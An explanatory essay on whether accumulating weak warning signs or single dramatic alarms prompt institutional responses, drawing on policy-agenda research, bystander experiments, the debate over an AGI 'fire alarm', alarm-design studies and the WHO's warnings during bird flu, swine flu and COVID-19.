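# Do gradual, ambiguous warning signs move institutions more than single alarms?

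## Graded warnings, single alarms and what counts as a response

Governments, regulators and companies learn about dangers in two broad ways. A graded warning is a series of signs, such as rising case counts or a string of worrying test results, that are each weak or open to dispute but add up over time. A single alarm is one event, declaration or disclosure that many people notice at once and read as a signal to act. Public policy researchers have long asked which of the two gets institutions to respond. Since 2022 the question has also become a practical one for artificial intelligence (AI), where new models, test results and accidents keep producing both kinds of warning. Pandemics, damage to the ozone layer, climate change and banking crises provide a longer record for comparison.

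Real cases usually combine gradual warnings with a single alarm. In the 1980s many Americans were dying of AIDS, but for years politicians did not speak of the disease. Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, date the change to the death of the film star Rock Hudson in 1985, after which the Reagan administration began to define the epidemic as a full-blown health crisis. They describe a similar pattern in the Netherlands, where experts had warned for years about drug production and worsening gang violence, but politicians had made neither a priority. On 18 September 2019 Derk Wiersum, a lawyer for a key witness against a gang leader, was murdered. The next day politicians professed shock and called for a joint approach. Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, give a third example. US policymakers had plenty of information about problems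 at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, but treated it as irrelevant until newspapers and broadcasters published photographs of the abuse.

None of these alarms added much to what experts already knew about the size of the problem. One more death from AIDS, for example, barely changes the statistics of an epidemic. The alarms led institutions to act on warning signs they had known about for years, so it is hard to say how much of the response was due to the alarms and how much to the earlier signs.

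### A ladder of responses

"Response" can mean anything from a speech to a staffed inspectorate, so comparing cases requires a scale. The response ladder has four rungs, from lowest to highest. The first is attention, such as press coverage or a legislative hearing. The second is a voluntary commitment, which no court or agency can enforce. The third is a binding rule, and the fourth is a binding rule that somebody also funds or enforces.

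Research on policymaking supports keeping these apart. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) treats agenda setting, adoption and implementation as distinct phases, each with its own obstacles, and notes that many issues reach the agenda without becoming policy. School shootings in the United States often get no further than the agenda. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) explains that on bitterly contested issues, a burst of attention draws in rival campaigners, whose many competing accounts of the problem crowd one another out.

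Three facts then describe any case: the highest rung reached, the delay between the warning and that rung, and the best rival explanation for the response. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, a binding rule that substantially changed how the country prevents and handles spills. The delay was a little over a year. DeLeo and colleagues write that the spill overcame a lengthy legislative deadlock. The rival explanation is that legislators had been fighting over the subject well before the spill, which may have affected when the law passed more than whether it passed.

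The ladder measures how far an institution committed itself, not whether the commitment would reduce the danger. This limit applies even to laws, on the top rung. DeLeo and colleagues point out that many laws that follow disasters only add money to existing programmes, without any assessment of whether those programmes work.

### Six weak signs or one strong one

Suppose an institution believes a danger has a 1% probability of being real, which is odds of 1 to 99. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief on new evidence, the odds are multiplied by how many times likelier the evidence is if the danger is real than if it is not. If six independent signs arrive, each twice as likely if the danger is real, the odds double six times to 64 to 99, a probability of about 39%. A single alarm that is 64 times as likely if the danger is real raises the probability to the same 39%.

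An ideal reasoner reaches the same probability after a series of signs as after a single alarm of equal total strength. If anything, the series is more useful, because the reasoner's estimate starts rising earlier. It reaches 4% after two signs and 14% after four, whereas with only the alarm it stays at 1% until the alarm comes. So if institutions respond more to alarms than to equally strong series of signs, either the signs were not independent or the institutions don't handle evidence as an ideal reasoner would.

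Correlated warnings add little evidence. Six news stories that all repeat one leaked memo provide about as much evidence as the memo alone. If the memo doubles the odds of an event that had a 1% probability, the probability rises to about 2%, however many stories repeat it. An official who ignores the sixth story may therefore have good reason to suspect that it contains nothing new. People can also copy one another's reactions. In a well-known experiment, participants in a room filling with smoke took their cue from whoever sat beside them.

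The other explanation is easiest to see in a hypothetical office with a notice threshold, where staff consider only evidence that multiplies the odds by ten or more and discard the rest. The alarm easily meets the threshold. None of the six signs does, so the office stays at 1% after receiving evidence that should have taken it to 39%. A second office has the same threshold but keeps its weak signs, and updates whenever the signs it has kept together reach a factor of ten.

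| Signs received | Ideal reasoner | Office that discards weak signs | Office that stores weak signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 4% | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| 4 | 14% | 1% | 14% |
| 5 | 24% | 1% | 14% |
| 6 | 39% | 1% | 14% |

The office with the drawer does not react to the first three signs, then reacts abruptly to the fourth. To an outsider, the fourth sign looks like an alarm, although it was no stronger than the other three.

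The same arithmetic covers mixed cases. Suppose the first office has dismissed two signs, each of which should have doubled the odds, and then receives an alarm that multiplies the odds by 16. The alarm alone justifies a probability of 14%. If it also prompts the staff to reconsider the two earlier signs, the combined factor is 64 and the probability is 39%. Part of the rise that follows the alarm is therefore due to the earlier signs.

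Setting a threshold for responding to warnings has some merit. Jones and Baumgartner argue that politics has too much information and too little attention, since interest groups, think tanks and agencies all have reasons to produce information. An office that studied every faint sign would do little else. It can also be right to wait for a higher probability before spending money. But a threshold for acting is different from a threshold for noticing. An institution that plans to act when the probability reaches 10% has to track it at 2% and 4%, or it will never learn that it has reached 10%.

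### Policy windows and focusing events

The office with a threshold is a simplified model. Political scientists have offered several accounts of how real institutions come to behave like it. The best known is in John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, which draws on interviews with people working on US health and transport policy. Kingdon described three streams that run through government largely independently of one another. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as a problem that government should deal with. In the policy stream, experts and officials develop proposals, often years before anyone wants them. The politics stream consists of elections, interest groups and the public mood. A policy window is a short period when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide.

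A warning therefore acts directly on only one of the streams. An institution at 39% can do nothing because nobody has drafted a workable rule, or because the governing party dislikes the one proposed. An alarm can also get credit for a law that was already drafted and whose supporters had just won an election. Many of the rival explanations for particular cases involve these other streams.

Within the problem stream, Kingdon distinguished indicators (statistics and other regular measures), feedback on existing programmes, and focusing events. Indicators alone often fail to draw attention and need, in Kingdon's words, "a little push", which a focusing event can provide. The political scientist Thomas Birkland later defined potential focusing events more strictly. They are sudden and fairly rare, and they cause harm, or reveal possible future harm, to a definable place or community. Policymakers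 and the public learn of them at almost the same time. Birkland contrasted such events with public health problems, which usually become known slowly as indicators build up.

The word "potential" matters because nobody can tell beforehand whether an event will have focal power, and many disasters turn out to have little. Signé reports Birkland's finding that focusing events do not automatically open policy windows. Much depends on whether the causes and harms are clear and whether organised groups are ready to use the event. DeLeo and colleagues add suddenness, severity and framing. Suddenness helps partly because officials can escape blame by saying nobody could have foreseen the event. Writers on AI have listed similar conditions for a "warning shot", an event short of catastrophe that makes a larger future danger vivid.

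DeLeo and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by O'Donovan, write that single events tend not to open policy windows, which open after experience with a problem has built up over several events. If so, a successful alarm is often the last in a series. The researchers conclude that indicators and focusing events lie on a continuum, and they sort crises by how fast indicators accumulate and how long the effects last. A brief, fast crisis behaves like a classic focusing event and fades from the agenda before anybody has learned much. When indicators climb slowly over years, policymakers have time to prepare. A brief outbreak with few cases usually fails to catch policymakers' attention. In a crisis that is both fast and long, such as COVID-19, the public stops following each rise in the figures and reacts to milestones such as the hundred-thousandth death, in effect treating round numbers as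 alarms.

Tosun and Howlett (2021), in *Managing slow onset events related to climate change*, expect gradual events to get less attention than shocks, but argue that public bureaucracies can change a gradual event's place on the government's agenda by reframing it. Officials therefore have some control over the threshold at which such an event gets noticed.

### Long neglect, then overcorrection

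Jones and Baumgartner's account is the closest of these to a mathematical version of the office with the drawer, and the only one tested against decades of data. In their ideal case, a government with many noisy indicators combines them as a stock index combines share prices, by weighting each one and adding them up, and then adjusts policy in proportion to the total. Year-to-year changes in policy would then follow a bell curve, with many moderate adjustments and almost no enormous ones. This is because, by the central limit theorem, the sum of many separate influences of roughly comparable weight follows a bell curve, even if each influence on its own does not.

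They looked at annual percentage changes in US federal budget authority from 1947 to 2003, adjusted for inflation and broken down by spending category. Compared with a bell curve, the distribution has more tiny and huge changes and fewer moderate ones.

Statisticians measure that shape with kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve and higher when a distribution has a tall peak and fat tails. Jones and Baumgartner simulated five random indicators, each chosen to be far from bell-shaped, with 10,000 draws apiece. The sum of the indicators had a kurtosis of 2.94, close to a bell curve's, when they were weighted equally, and 5.65 when one had a weight of 0.8 and the other four 0.05 each. Focusing on one indicator and neglecting the rest is therefore enough to move the distribution toward the shape seen in real budgets. They argue that policymakers do this habitually. Neglected indicators drift,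 and the error builds up until policymakers rush to catch up and overshoot.

Institutions also add friction, because opponents can use vetoes and procedures to block action. If S is the strength of a signal and R is the response, then without friction the response is proportional to the signal, R = βS, where β is a constant. A fixed amount of friction, C, reduces the response to R = βS − C. But Jones and Baumgartner think that friction falls as the signal gets stronger, because opponents give up or join the other side. They model this as R = βS³, so weak signals get almost no response and strong ones get a large one.

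If strength is counted in doublings of the odds, each weak sign in the earlier example has strength 1 and the alarm has strength 6. Under the cube rule, with β set to 1, six weak signs answered one at a time draw a total response of 6, while the alarm draws 6³, or 216. The cube is an arbitrary choice, as Jones and Baumgartner say, but any curve that starts at zero and bends upward favours the alarm, whereas one that starts at zero and flattens as it rises favours the weak signs. With a square root, for example, the six signs still draw 6 and the alarm only about 2.4. Much of the dispute over graded warnings and single alarms depends on which way this curve bends. Jones and Baumgartner allow that human attention might sometimes follow the flattening curve, with a quick overreaction that then dampens down. They expect the upward bend in American government because its institutions build in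 delay, but they admit that for attention itself "there is no way to be absolutely certain".

Their fullest simulation adds memory. Any unanswered part of a signal is added to the next one, though signals of the opposite sign can cancel it. Across a million simulated periods, any appreciable friction produced a distribution of changes with a tall peak and fat tails. Real budget changes were even more extreme. Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues (2006), in *Are Political Systems Poised between the “Order” of Friction and the “Chaos” of Urgency?*, examined that gap using ten sets of budget data from six countries. They concluded that friction and accumulated error can explain long quiet spells and moderate jumps, but that the very largest changes need a further explanation. They propose a collective sense of urgency that feeds on itself, as a fad does. If they are right, an alarm does more than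 trigger a response to the signals that have built up.

The budget evidence shows that governments do not respond smoothly to a broad index of conditions, and it covers every kind of spending, so it is not a selection of dramatic cases. However, the argument works by elimination and requires inputs that are not highly correlated, as the 2006 paper states. A war or a deep recession moves dozens of indicators together, so some of the fat tails may simply reflect abrupt changes in the world. Annual changes can also conceal slow responses that add up. Jones and Baumgartner estimate that the typical programme has grown by about 4% a year since 1947, and a budget growing at that rate multiplies ninefold by 2003 without a large change in any single year.

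The pattern also varies with the rules an institution works under. *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) compared countries and linked differences in the strength of the pattern to differences in formal institutions. The 2006 paper found that local governments were less prone to jumps than national ones. Many local governments must balance their budgets by law, which ties spending to revenue whether or not anybody is paying attention. Such a requirement resembles a pre-committed trigger, a rule fixed in advance that a given reading or finding requires a given action.

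### Creeping crises

Boin and colleagues examine the same lag by focusing on the threat. They define a creeping crisis as a threat to widely shared values or life-sustaining systems that develops over time and space, shows itself early through precursor events, receives varying amounts of attention, and gets an inadequate response from the authorities. Attention does not necessarily rise with the threat. One of their examples is antibiotic resistance, which grows for years and surfaces as a superbug in one hospital and then another, with each outbreak looking manageable.

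Their account adds two mechanisms that the office with a threshold lacks. A partial response can make matters worse, because treating a symptom reduces the pressure to act and lets the underlying threat build again. A society may also notice a creeping crisis and decide to live with it. People like cheap antibiotics, cars and free online services, and may be unwilling to give them up. Politicians have a further motive to ignore a long-running danger, since drawing attention to it invites questions about why they did nothing earlier. Where such interests explain the inaction, better measurement will not fix it, and even a loud alarm may produce little more than a show of concern.

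The definition of a creeping crisis includes an inadequate response, so it excludes slow threats that officials handled in good time. Anyone who studies creeping crises to learn how well institutions cope with gradual danger will therefore find that they cope badly. Boin and colleagues do list successful management of such crises among the questions for future research.

### Forgotten alarms and quiet successes

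This is one example of a selection problem that affects the whole subject. People remember alarms that changed something and forget those that led to nothing. They seldom hear of graded warnings that officials acted on early, because the disaster then doesn't happen or does less damage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten of 100 alarms and ten of 100 graded warnings each lead to a new law. If historians recall nine of the laws that followed alarms and three of those that followed graded warnings, alarms will look three times as effective even though the two are equally effective. The count will also leave out the 180 alarms and graded warnings that led to no law.

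Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, compared 85 countries over eight years to see whether those with more frequent or more severe natural disasters went on to improve their policies for reducing disaster risk. Generally they did not. The study counted disasters whether or not anything came of them, which avoids the bias of looking only at those that led to reform. The result held after the researchers controlled for national income, initial policy quality and type of hazard, and it held for several measures of severity, including deaths and economic losses. Eight years may be too short to catch slow reforms, and an average over 85 countries can hide a few in which a disaster led to major change. Still, the result is evidence against the view that a bad enough shock reliably moves governments.

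Successful preparation is harder to count when no catastrophe follows to make it well known. DeLeo and colleagues describe a possible example from the 2000s. As avian influenza spread slowly, US policymakers reorganised emergency health response and revised the liability laws for vaccines, although the virus never became a pandemic. A comparison that starts from well-known laws and works back to their causes will therefore tend to find an alarm. Following each warning forward to whatever level of response it reached reduces this bias but cannot remove it, because nobody keeps a register of the weak signs that institutions discarded.

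## The smoke-filled room and the argument over fire alarms

In their 1968 smoke-filled room experiment, the American psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley investigated why onlookers so often do nothing in an emergency. They asked participants to fill in a questionnaire, let smoke flow into the room through a vent, and waited to see who would report it. Some participants sat alone, some sat with two actors instructed to ignore the smoke, and the rest sat in groups of three with no actors.

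Of the people who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with the two passive actors. Somebody reported it in three of the eight groups of three. The other five groups stayed put, even when the smoke was thick enough to make them cough. A group needs only one person to speak up, so if three people each had a 75% chance of reporting and ignored one another, at least one would report in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Eight groups is a small sample, but luck is an unlikely explanation. Even if people on their own reported smoke only half the time, three or fewer groups out of eight would respond in only about one experiment in 800.

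Katja Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, recounts that the participants who stayed said they had decided there was no fire, not that they had been afraid of looking foolish. Many thought the smoke was steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two suspected a "truth gas" meant to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. Nearly all said they had paid little or no attention to the other people in the room, which is hard to reconcile with the results.

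The participants' answers don't settle why they failed to act. Perhaps they were worried and hid it, or perhaps each took the others' calm as evidence that nothing was wrong, when the others were calm for the same reason. Latané and Darley leaned towards the second explanation. Grace also mentions an earlier experiment of theirs, in which people responded less to an emergency that others could see too, even though the others could not see how they responded. Embarrassment can hardly explain that result. A warning would need to give people permission to act if they are hiding their fear, but better information if they have misread their neighbours.

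### Yudkowsky's argument

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied the experiment to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. He observes that people hesitate when they see smoke coming from under a door but walk out when an alarm rings, even though the smoke is stronger evidence of fire because most alarms are false. He reasons that if doubt about the fire were holding them back, they would hesitate more over the alarm, and concludes that they are afraid of looking foolish and mistake this fear for uncertainty. On his account, a fire alarm works by creating common knowledge: everybody knows it is ringing, knows that everybody else knows, and so on, so nobody loses face by leaving.

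He then argues that no development in AI will play this role before AGI arrives, because people can explain every sign away. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, observers learned something about progress in AI, but also that a machine could play chess without much general intelligence. Yudkowsky thought that AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, was stronger evidence because it used more general methods, but people could still argue that Go had turned out to be easy too.

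Yudkowsky also did not expect experts to sound the alarm in time. Leading researchers had written that AGI was far off because they couldn't see how to build it, because their daily work was so difficult, and because existing systems were still so stupid. He expected all three to remain true, or arguable, until very shortly before AGI arrived. He cited Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. He also cited the physicist Enrico Fermi, who in 1939 was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky concluded that people who wait for an alarm will wait too long, and should act on ambiguous signs instead.

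The historical examples are weaker evidence than they appear because Yudkowsky chose forecasts that failed. He grants that people also said flight was decades away when it really was. The examples show that an expert's confidence that something is far off can be a poor guide, which is enough for his case against complacency, but not that institutions never respond to signs they are unsure about.

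### Do alarms free people to act?

Grace agrees that shame makes people less cautious, but doubts that fire alarms fix this, because people often ignore them. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment that added an alarm, participants surrounded by actors still stayed seated. That video and the month of tweets Grace collected about ignored alarms cannot show how common this is, but a controlled experiment also found people ignoring an alarm. Kinateder and Warren (2016), in *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments*, tested 150 people with a siren and flashing lights instead of smoke, half of them in a laboratory and half in a virtual copy of it. Going by the reported odds ratios, 17 of 25 people in the real room left when alone, and 3 of 25 left when an actor beside them ignored the alarm. When the actor left, 23 of 25 did too.

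One passive companion cut departures from 68% to 12%, an effect similar to that of two passive companions in the smoke experiment. This is direct evidence against the idea that an alarm stops people from being influenced by their neighbours' inaction. A passive companion also reduced departures in the virtual room, but by less. Because the study took place in a university laboratory, the percentages are a poor guide to how many people would leave a real fire, but the differences between conditions are large.

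Spoken instructions may get people to leave more effectively than an alarm sound. *Pedestrian behavior during evacuation from road tunnel in smoke condition* (2018) describes an experiment in which a bus carrying passengers stopped inside a tunnel. The passengers knew they were taking part in an evacuation experiment, but not what would happen. They talked about the smoke when it surrounded the bus, and became alarmed when a siren sounded, but stayed in their seats. The first nine got up only after a recorded voice announced a fire and directed people to the nearest emergency exit. The experiment had no comparison group without the voice, so some passengers might have left a few seconds later even if they hadn't heard it.

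Yudkowsky's claim about common knowledge has better support. In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) showed people videos of two characters witnessing an event, such as a coffee spill, either in plain view of each other or while hidden. When the event was public, 89.5% of participants agreed that it was reasonable to credit the characters with beliefs about each other's beliefs 18 layers deep, compared with 17.5% when each character had seen it privately. The researchers also cite experiments on a hunt that succeeds only if both hunters turn up, in which people were more likely to join after a public smoke signal than after a sequence of one-way messages.

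So public signals do help people coordinate. But as Grace points out, common knowledge that an alarm is ringing is different from common knowledge that one ought to leave. In a student dormitory, for example, everybody may know that everybody ignores the alarm. Even people who agree that it is time to act may disagree about what to do, if one wants to go and look and another wants to jump out of the window.

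### How groups come round

People do leave burning buildings, and societies do act on uncertain dangers, so if alarms don't usually get groups to act, something else must. Grace describes a gradual exchange. Somebody asks casually whether anyone can smell smoke, another person sniffs and sounds slightly more worried, a third goes to look, and the group's concern rises or falls with each report. Embarrassment slows this exchange but seldom stops it altogether, though a joke can end it too early. Whoever leaves first risks ridicule but makes leaving easier for the next person. Kinateder and Warren's results fit this account. Across both rooms, 38 of 50 people left when the actor did, compared with 26 of 50 who had no companion.

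One of Grace's historical examples is recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genetic material from different organisms. Concern began with a few people and grew until scientists met at the Asilomar conference to discuss the risks, though some colleagues kept objecting until the end. This and Grace's other cases are brief sketches from memory or a quick search. They show that ambiguous evidence can lead to action, but not how often it does or whether the action comes in time. Grace admits that the process looks fairly unhealthy and may not be adequate for AI.

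The 1968 experiment supports a premise that both writers share, that people are less likely to respond to an ambiguous danger when those around them are passive. It included no alarm, so it cannot test Yudkowsky's account of what alarms do. It lasted only minutes, too short to test whether concern builds up over months or years, and it provides no evidence on whether the signs of dangerous AI will stay ambiguous. It also does not prove that the groups were wrong, since there was no fire, and Grace suggests that people on their own may sometimes be too jumpy.

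Grace's further point, that people build alarms, matters more for institutions. Somebody decides in advance how much smoke will set one off and who must then leave the building. Writing a cautious rule long before an emergency doesn't make anyone look frightened, and people who follow it later can say they are only obeying the rule. A government or company could likewise commit in advance to a trigger for acting on AI, instead of waiting for a development that nobody disputes. It would still have to choose the threshold, and people could argue about whether a system had reached it.

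### Yes-or-no alarms and likelihood alarms

The designer of such a rule must also decide how many levels of alarm to have and how easily each one goes off. Engineers have studied the same choice for cockpits, hospitals and control rooms. An alarm that rarely misses an emergency must go off on weak evidence, so many of its alerts will be false. Where emergencies are rare, often fewer than 30% of alerts are genuine. Operators then respond slowly or stop responding, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. In one experiment, 8% of participants responded to nearly every alarm when half the alarms were genuine, compared with 90% when nine in ten were.

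In 1988, Robert Sorkin and two colleagues proposed a remedy, a likelihood alarm that shows operators how probable the danger is. A simple version has an amber light for a possible fault and a red one for a probable fault. In their own test, which had just four participants, the likelihood alarm improved decisions only under a heavy workload.

Rebecca Wiczorek and Dietrich Manzey, of the Technische Universität Berlin, ran a larger test in 2014. They put 60 people in charge of a simulated chemical plant. An automatic system inspected a container every eight seconds while the participants also did arithmetic to order supplies. Half the participants had a yes-or-no alarm that produced 68 alerts per 100 containers. The others had a likelihood alarm that divided the same number of alerts into 52 amber warnings and 16 red alarms, of which 14 were genuine. Participants lost points for leaving a faulty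 container alone and for repairing a sound one.

Participants who couldn't check a container acted on about two-thirds of alerts from the yes-or-no alarm. With the likelihood alarm, they acted on 99% of red alarms and 31% of amber warnings, and made fewer wrong decisions. The cry-wolf effect had moved to the amber level, where ignoring an alert was less likely to mean missing a fault.

When participants could check alerts, those with the yes-or-no alarm checked 92% of them. Those with the likelihood alarm checked amber warnings just as often but only 37% of red ones, and acted on the rest without checking. Both groups made few mistakes, at about the same rate. But those with the likelihood alarm got more of their arithmetic right, whether or not they could check alerts.

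Evidence from cockpits is less favourable. In a dissertation reporting four experiments with an air traffic display, Colcombe found that frequent false alarms made people worse at their other task, and that likelihood alerts did not eliminate this effect.

A later experiment in Berlin was less favorable to graded alarms. It again tested a sensitive yes-or-no alarm and a likelihood alarm, and added a likelihood alarm with an extra level and a strict yes-or-no alarm that went off only on stronger evidence. Participants could not check the containers. They performed best with the strict alarm and even missed the fewest faults with it, although its stricter threshold meant that the alarm itself overlooked more.

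The settings explain how this could happen. Of 100 containers, 30 were faulty. The sensitive alarm flagged about 68 containers, including 29 of the faulty ones, and the strict alarm flagged about 32, including 22 of the faulty ones. Someone who acts on a random two-thirds of the sensitive alarm's alerts will miss about 11 faulty containers, compared with eight for someone who acts on every alert from the strict alarm.

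Most participants with the extra level also treated the graded scale much like a strict yes-or-no alarm. Ten out of 14 ignored nearly all the lower warnings, and half responded to nearly all the higher ones.

This is good evidence for a single, strict alarm when people must act at once and have no other information. An amber warning is more useful to people who can investigate before acting. The participants also had an advantage that institutions lack when they face a catastrophe that has never happened. They practised on 100 containers, heard a sound whenever they made a mistake, and then learned exactly how reliable the alarm was.

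### The colour-coded terror alert

Public bodies use graded scales too, such as the World Health Organization's pandemic alert levels. In March 2002, six months after the attacks of 11 September, the US government introduced one for terrorism. The Homeland Security Advisory System had five colours, from green for a low risk of attack to red for a severe one. The national level only ever moved between yellow, the middle colour, and orange, the next one up. Officials used red once, in August 2006, for flights from Britain to the United States after British police uncovered a plot to bomb airliners.

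In 2009 a task force set up by the Department of Homeland Security reported that the public was at best indifferent to the system and at worst had lost confidence in it. The department replaced it in April 2011, saying the colours gave people little practical information. Alerts under the new system were to describe a particular threat, recommend what to do, and expire on a fixed date unless officials renewed them.

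The new threshold was so high that the department issued no alerts for more than four years. In December 2015 it added a lower level, the bulletin, for threats too general to justify an alert. The official complaints about the colours were mainly about vagueness, so the episode is weak evidence against graded scales themselves. The colours also differed from the Berlin alarms in two ways that probably mattered. The public seldom found out whether a warning had been right, and an orange alert had no obvious equivalent of the repair button.

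### From people to institutions

Officials can also fear looking foolish, and one agency may take another's inaction as a sign that all is well. Knowing one another may not help. Bode, Holl and colleagues (2015), in *Disentangling the Impact of Social Groups on Response Times and Movement Dynamics*, found that people in social groups took longer to start moving in a simulated evacuation. But unlike three strangers with questionnaires, institutions can make it somebody's job to watch for warning signs, keep records of weak ones, and give staff time to check them. Expertise may also help. *Risk perception in fire evacuation behavior revisited* (2015), a research review, cites a study in which experts relied less on information from others than untrained people did.

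The likelihood experiments apply best to a duty officer or analyst who handles many similar alerts and soon learns which were false. They apply less well to a cabinet weighing a danger it has never faced, whose ministers may disagree about what the warning means as well as how likely it is to be true.

The experiments differ most from institutions in what counts as a response. A participant in the smoke experiment only had to walk out and tell someone, which counts as attention, the lowest rung of the response ladder. A binding rule needs the agreement of people who may lose by it and can block it. Such opponents are central to Jones and Baumgartner's account of friction in government, but neither the smoke-filled room nor the simulated chemical plant had any.

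## Pandemics: the warnings before and during COVID-19

Disease outbreaks give governments both kinds of warning. Case counts build up week by week, and officials can dispute what any one of them means. The World Health Organization (WHO) can also sound a single alarm by declaring a public health emergency of international concern. It did so for COVID-19 on 30 January 2020, but most governments did not take strong measures until March. Before COVID-19, the United States spent billions of dollars during one flu outbreak preparing for a pandemic that had not started, and during a later one critics accused the WHO of overreacting to a mild pandemic.

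### Bird flu and preparing early

In 2003 the H5N1 strain of bird flu began infecting people in Southeast Asia. It never infected more than 120 people in a year, according to DeLeo and colleagues, but it killed more than half of those known to have caught it, and experts feared that it would start to pass easily from person to person. On 1 November 2005 President George W. Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for a flu pandemic. In December Congress approved $3.8 billion and shielded vaccine makers from most lawsuits. This was a binding rule with funding, the top rung of the response ladder. Congress acted about two years after the warnings began, when there had been no American cases.

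Rob DeLeo, who led that research, calls this anticipatory policymaking, meaning that a government acts on a problem before it becomes a crisis. Murphy's *Getting Ready for Disaster* reports DeLeo's view that disease is a promising area for it, because counts of cases and deaths are relatively unambiguous and experts can project them forward. But politicians act on the counts only if someone persuades them that a crisis is coming, and other people may have reasons to argue the opposite.

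DeLeo and colleagues compared the number of human cases in six outbreaks with how often the diseases came up in the *Congressional Record* and the *New York Times* between 1995 and 2020. When bird flu cases rose by one standard deviation, about eight cases, entries in the *Record* rose by 32%. For severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a coronavirus that killed more than 770 people between 2002 and 2004, a rise of about 685 cases went with a 16% increase. Bird flu cases had no statistically clear effect on the newspaper's coverage. Legislators may have followed the case counts without much prompting from the press, but the difference between the bird flu estimates for the *Record* and the *Times* could be due to chance. The study also measured only talk in Congress, which is the weakest form of institutional response.

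Hurricane Katrina is another possible explanation for the money. It had flooded New Orleans nine weeks before Bush's request, and an administration under attack for failing to prepare for one disaster had good reason to prepare visibly for another. If Katrina mattered, the money was partly a response to an alarm about storms, not only to the graded warning about flu. Nobody could tell whether the preparations were any good, because, as DeLeo told Murphy, the outbreak that would have tested them never came.

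### Swine flu and the six phases

In 2009 the WHO already had a six-phase scale for flu pandemics, which ran from viruses circulating only among animals to sustained spread between people in at least two regions of the world. After a new H1N1 swine flu appeared in Mexico, the WHO declared an international emergency on 25 April. It moved to phase 4 two days later, to phase 5 on 29 April and to phase 6, a full pandemic, on 11 June. Some governments had tied their plans and vaccine contracts to the phases, so the scale worked partly as a trigger for actions they had committed to in advance.

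However, the phases measured how far a virus had spread, not how ill it made people. The disease turned out milder than many had feared, and several European governments had vaccine they did not need. Critics at the Council of Europe accused the WHO of exaggerating the threat, and some suspected that advisers with ties to drug companies had influenced the agency. In 2011, an outside review found no evidence of misconduct, but it called the phases needlessly complex and faulted the lack of a clear measure of severity. The WHO replaced the phases with a simpler scheme in 2013.

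The criticism may have delayed the WHO's next alarm. CMAJ, a Canadian medical journal, summarised a report on the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, which found that the WHO was "smarting" from the charge of alarmism. The WHO did not declare an emergency until August 2014, two or three months after the epidemic's size was clear. The report also blamed tight budgets and deep staff cuts at the WHO's Africa office, so fear of another false alarm explains only part of the delay. The case is still a good institutional example of Yudkowsky's point that people hold back for fear of looking foolish.

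### From Wuhan to the word "pandemic"

The Independent Panel's *COVID-19* (2021) has the fullest chronology of the pandemic's early months. The panel, a group of outside experts, reviewed the response at the request of WHO member states. It found that despite years of warnings about a coming pandemic, preparedness had received too little money and national plans had been tested too rarely.

COVID-19 was detected quickly. Doctors in Wuhan noticed unusual cases of pneumonia in December 2019, and on 31 December the WHO learned of them by three routes. Taiwan's disease control agency emailed to ask about press reports, a disease-monitoring website carried a translation of a Chinese news article, and the WHO's office in China saw a bulletin from the Wuhan health authorities. All three traced back to what the Wuhan authorities had announced or told hospitals, so they were not independent.

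| Date | Warning | Government action |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | Wuhan announces 27 cases of unexplained pneumonia | Taiwan starts checking passengers from Wuhan |
| 5 January 2020 | WHO alerts all governments | US disease control agency sets up its response team two days later |
| 13 January | Thailand confirms the first case outside China | Some places are already screening travellers |
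| 20 January | Chinese experts confirm spread between people | China locks down Wuhan on 23 January |
| 22–23 January | WHO Emergency Committee splits | |
| 30 January | WHO declares an international emergency, with 98 cases in 18 countries outside China | A minority of governments begin a comprehensive response |
| Late February | US finds the virus spreading within communities | Congress passes $8.3 billion in emergency funding, law on 6 March |
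| 9 March | Italy's death toll passes 400 | Italy locks down the whole country |
| 11 March | WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic, with 118,000 cases in 114 countries | France locks down on 17 March, Britain on 23 March |

The WHO's director-general declares an emergency on the advice of an Emergency Committee of experts, under a binding agreement called the International Health Regulations. The regulations list four signs of a potential emergency: a serious effect on public health, an unusual or unexpected event, a significant risk of spread across borders, and a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions. A country must report an event that shows any two. The panel thought the Wuhan outbreak probably already qualified as an emergency when the committee first met on 22 January. It also thought the WHO could have told countries to assume the virus was spreading between people until evidence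 showed otherwise. The WHO instead based its advice on the balance of existing evidence, as it usually did.

The committee's split delayed the declaration by eight days. Another 41 days passed before WHO called the outbreak a pandemic, and most governments did little for much of that time. The eight days mattered, because early days matter more when an outbreak is doubling, but the longer delay came after the alarm. The alarm was also specific. The committee said that countries could still interrupt the spread if they found and isolated cases, traced contacts and promoted social distancing.

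### What governments reacted to

Most governments did not act on the formal alarm, and some of the earliest responses came before it. The panel calls February 2020 a "lost month". It says this happened because governments did not appreciate the threat or know how to respond, and because waiting seemed less disruptive than acting while the consequences were uncertain. Many also did not understand that an international emergency was the WHO's highest level of alarm, which is why people began to demand that it use the word "pandemic". A clearer alarm might have corrected that misunderstanding, but it would have done less to persuade governments to accept immediate and certain disruption to prevent a disaster that might never have happened anyway.

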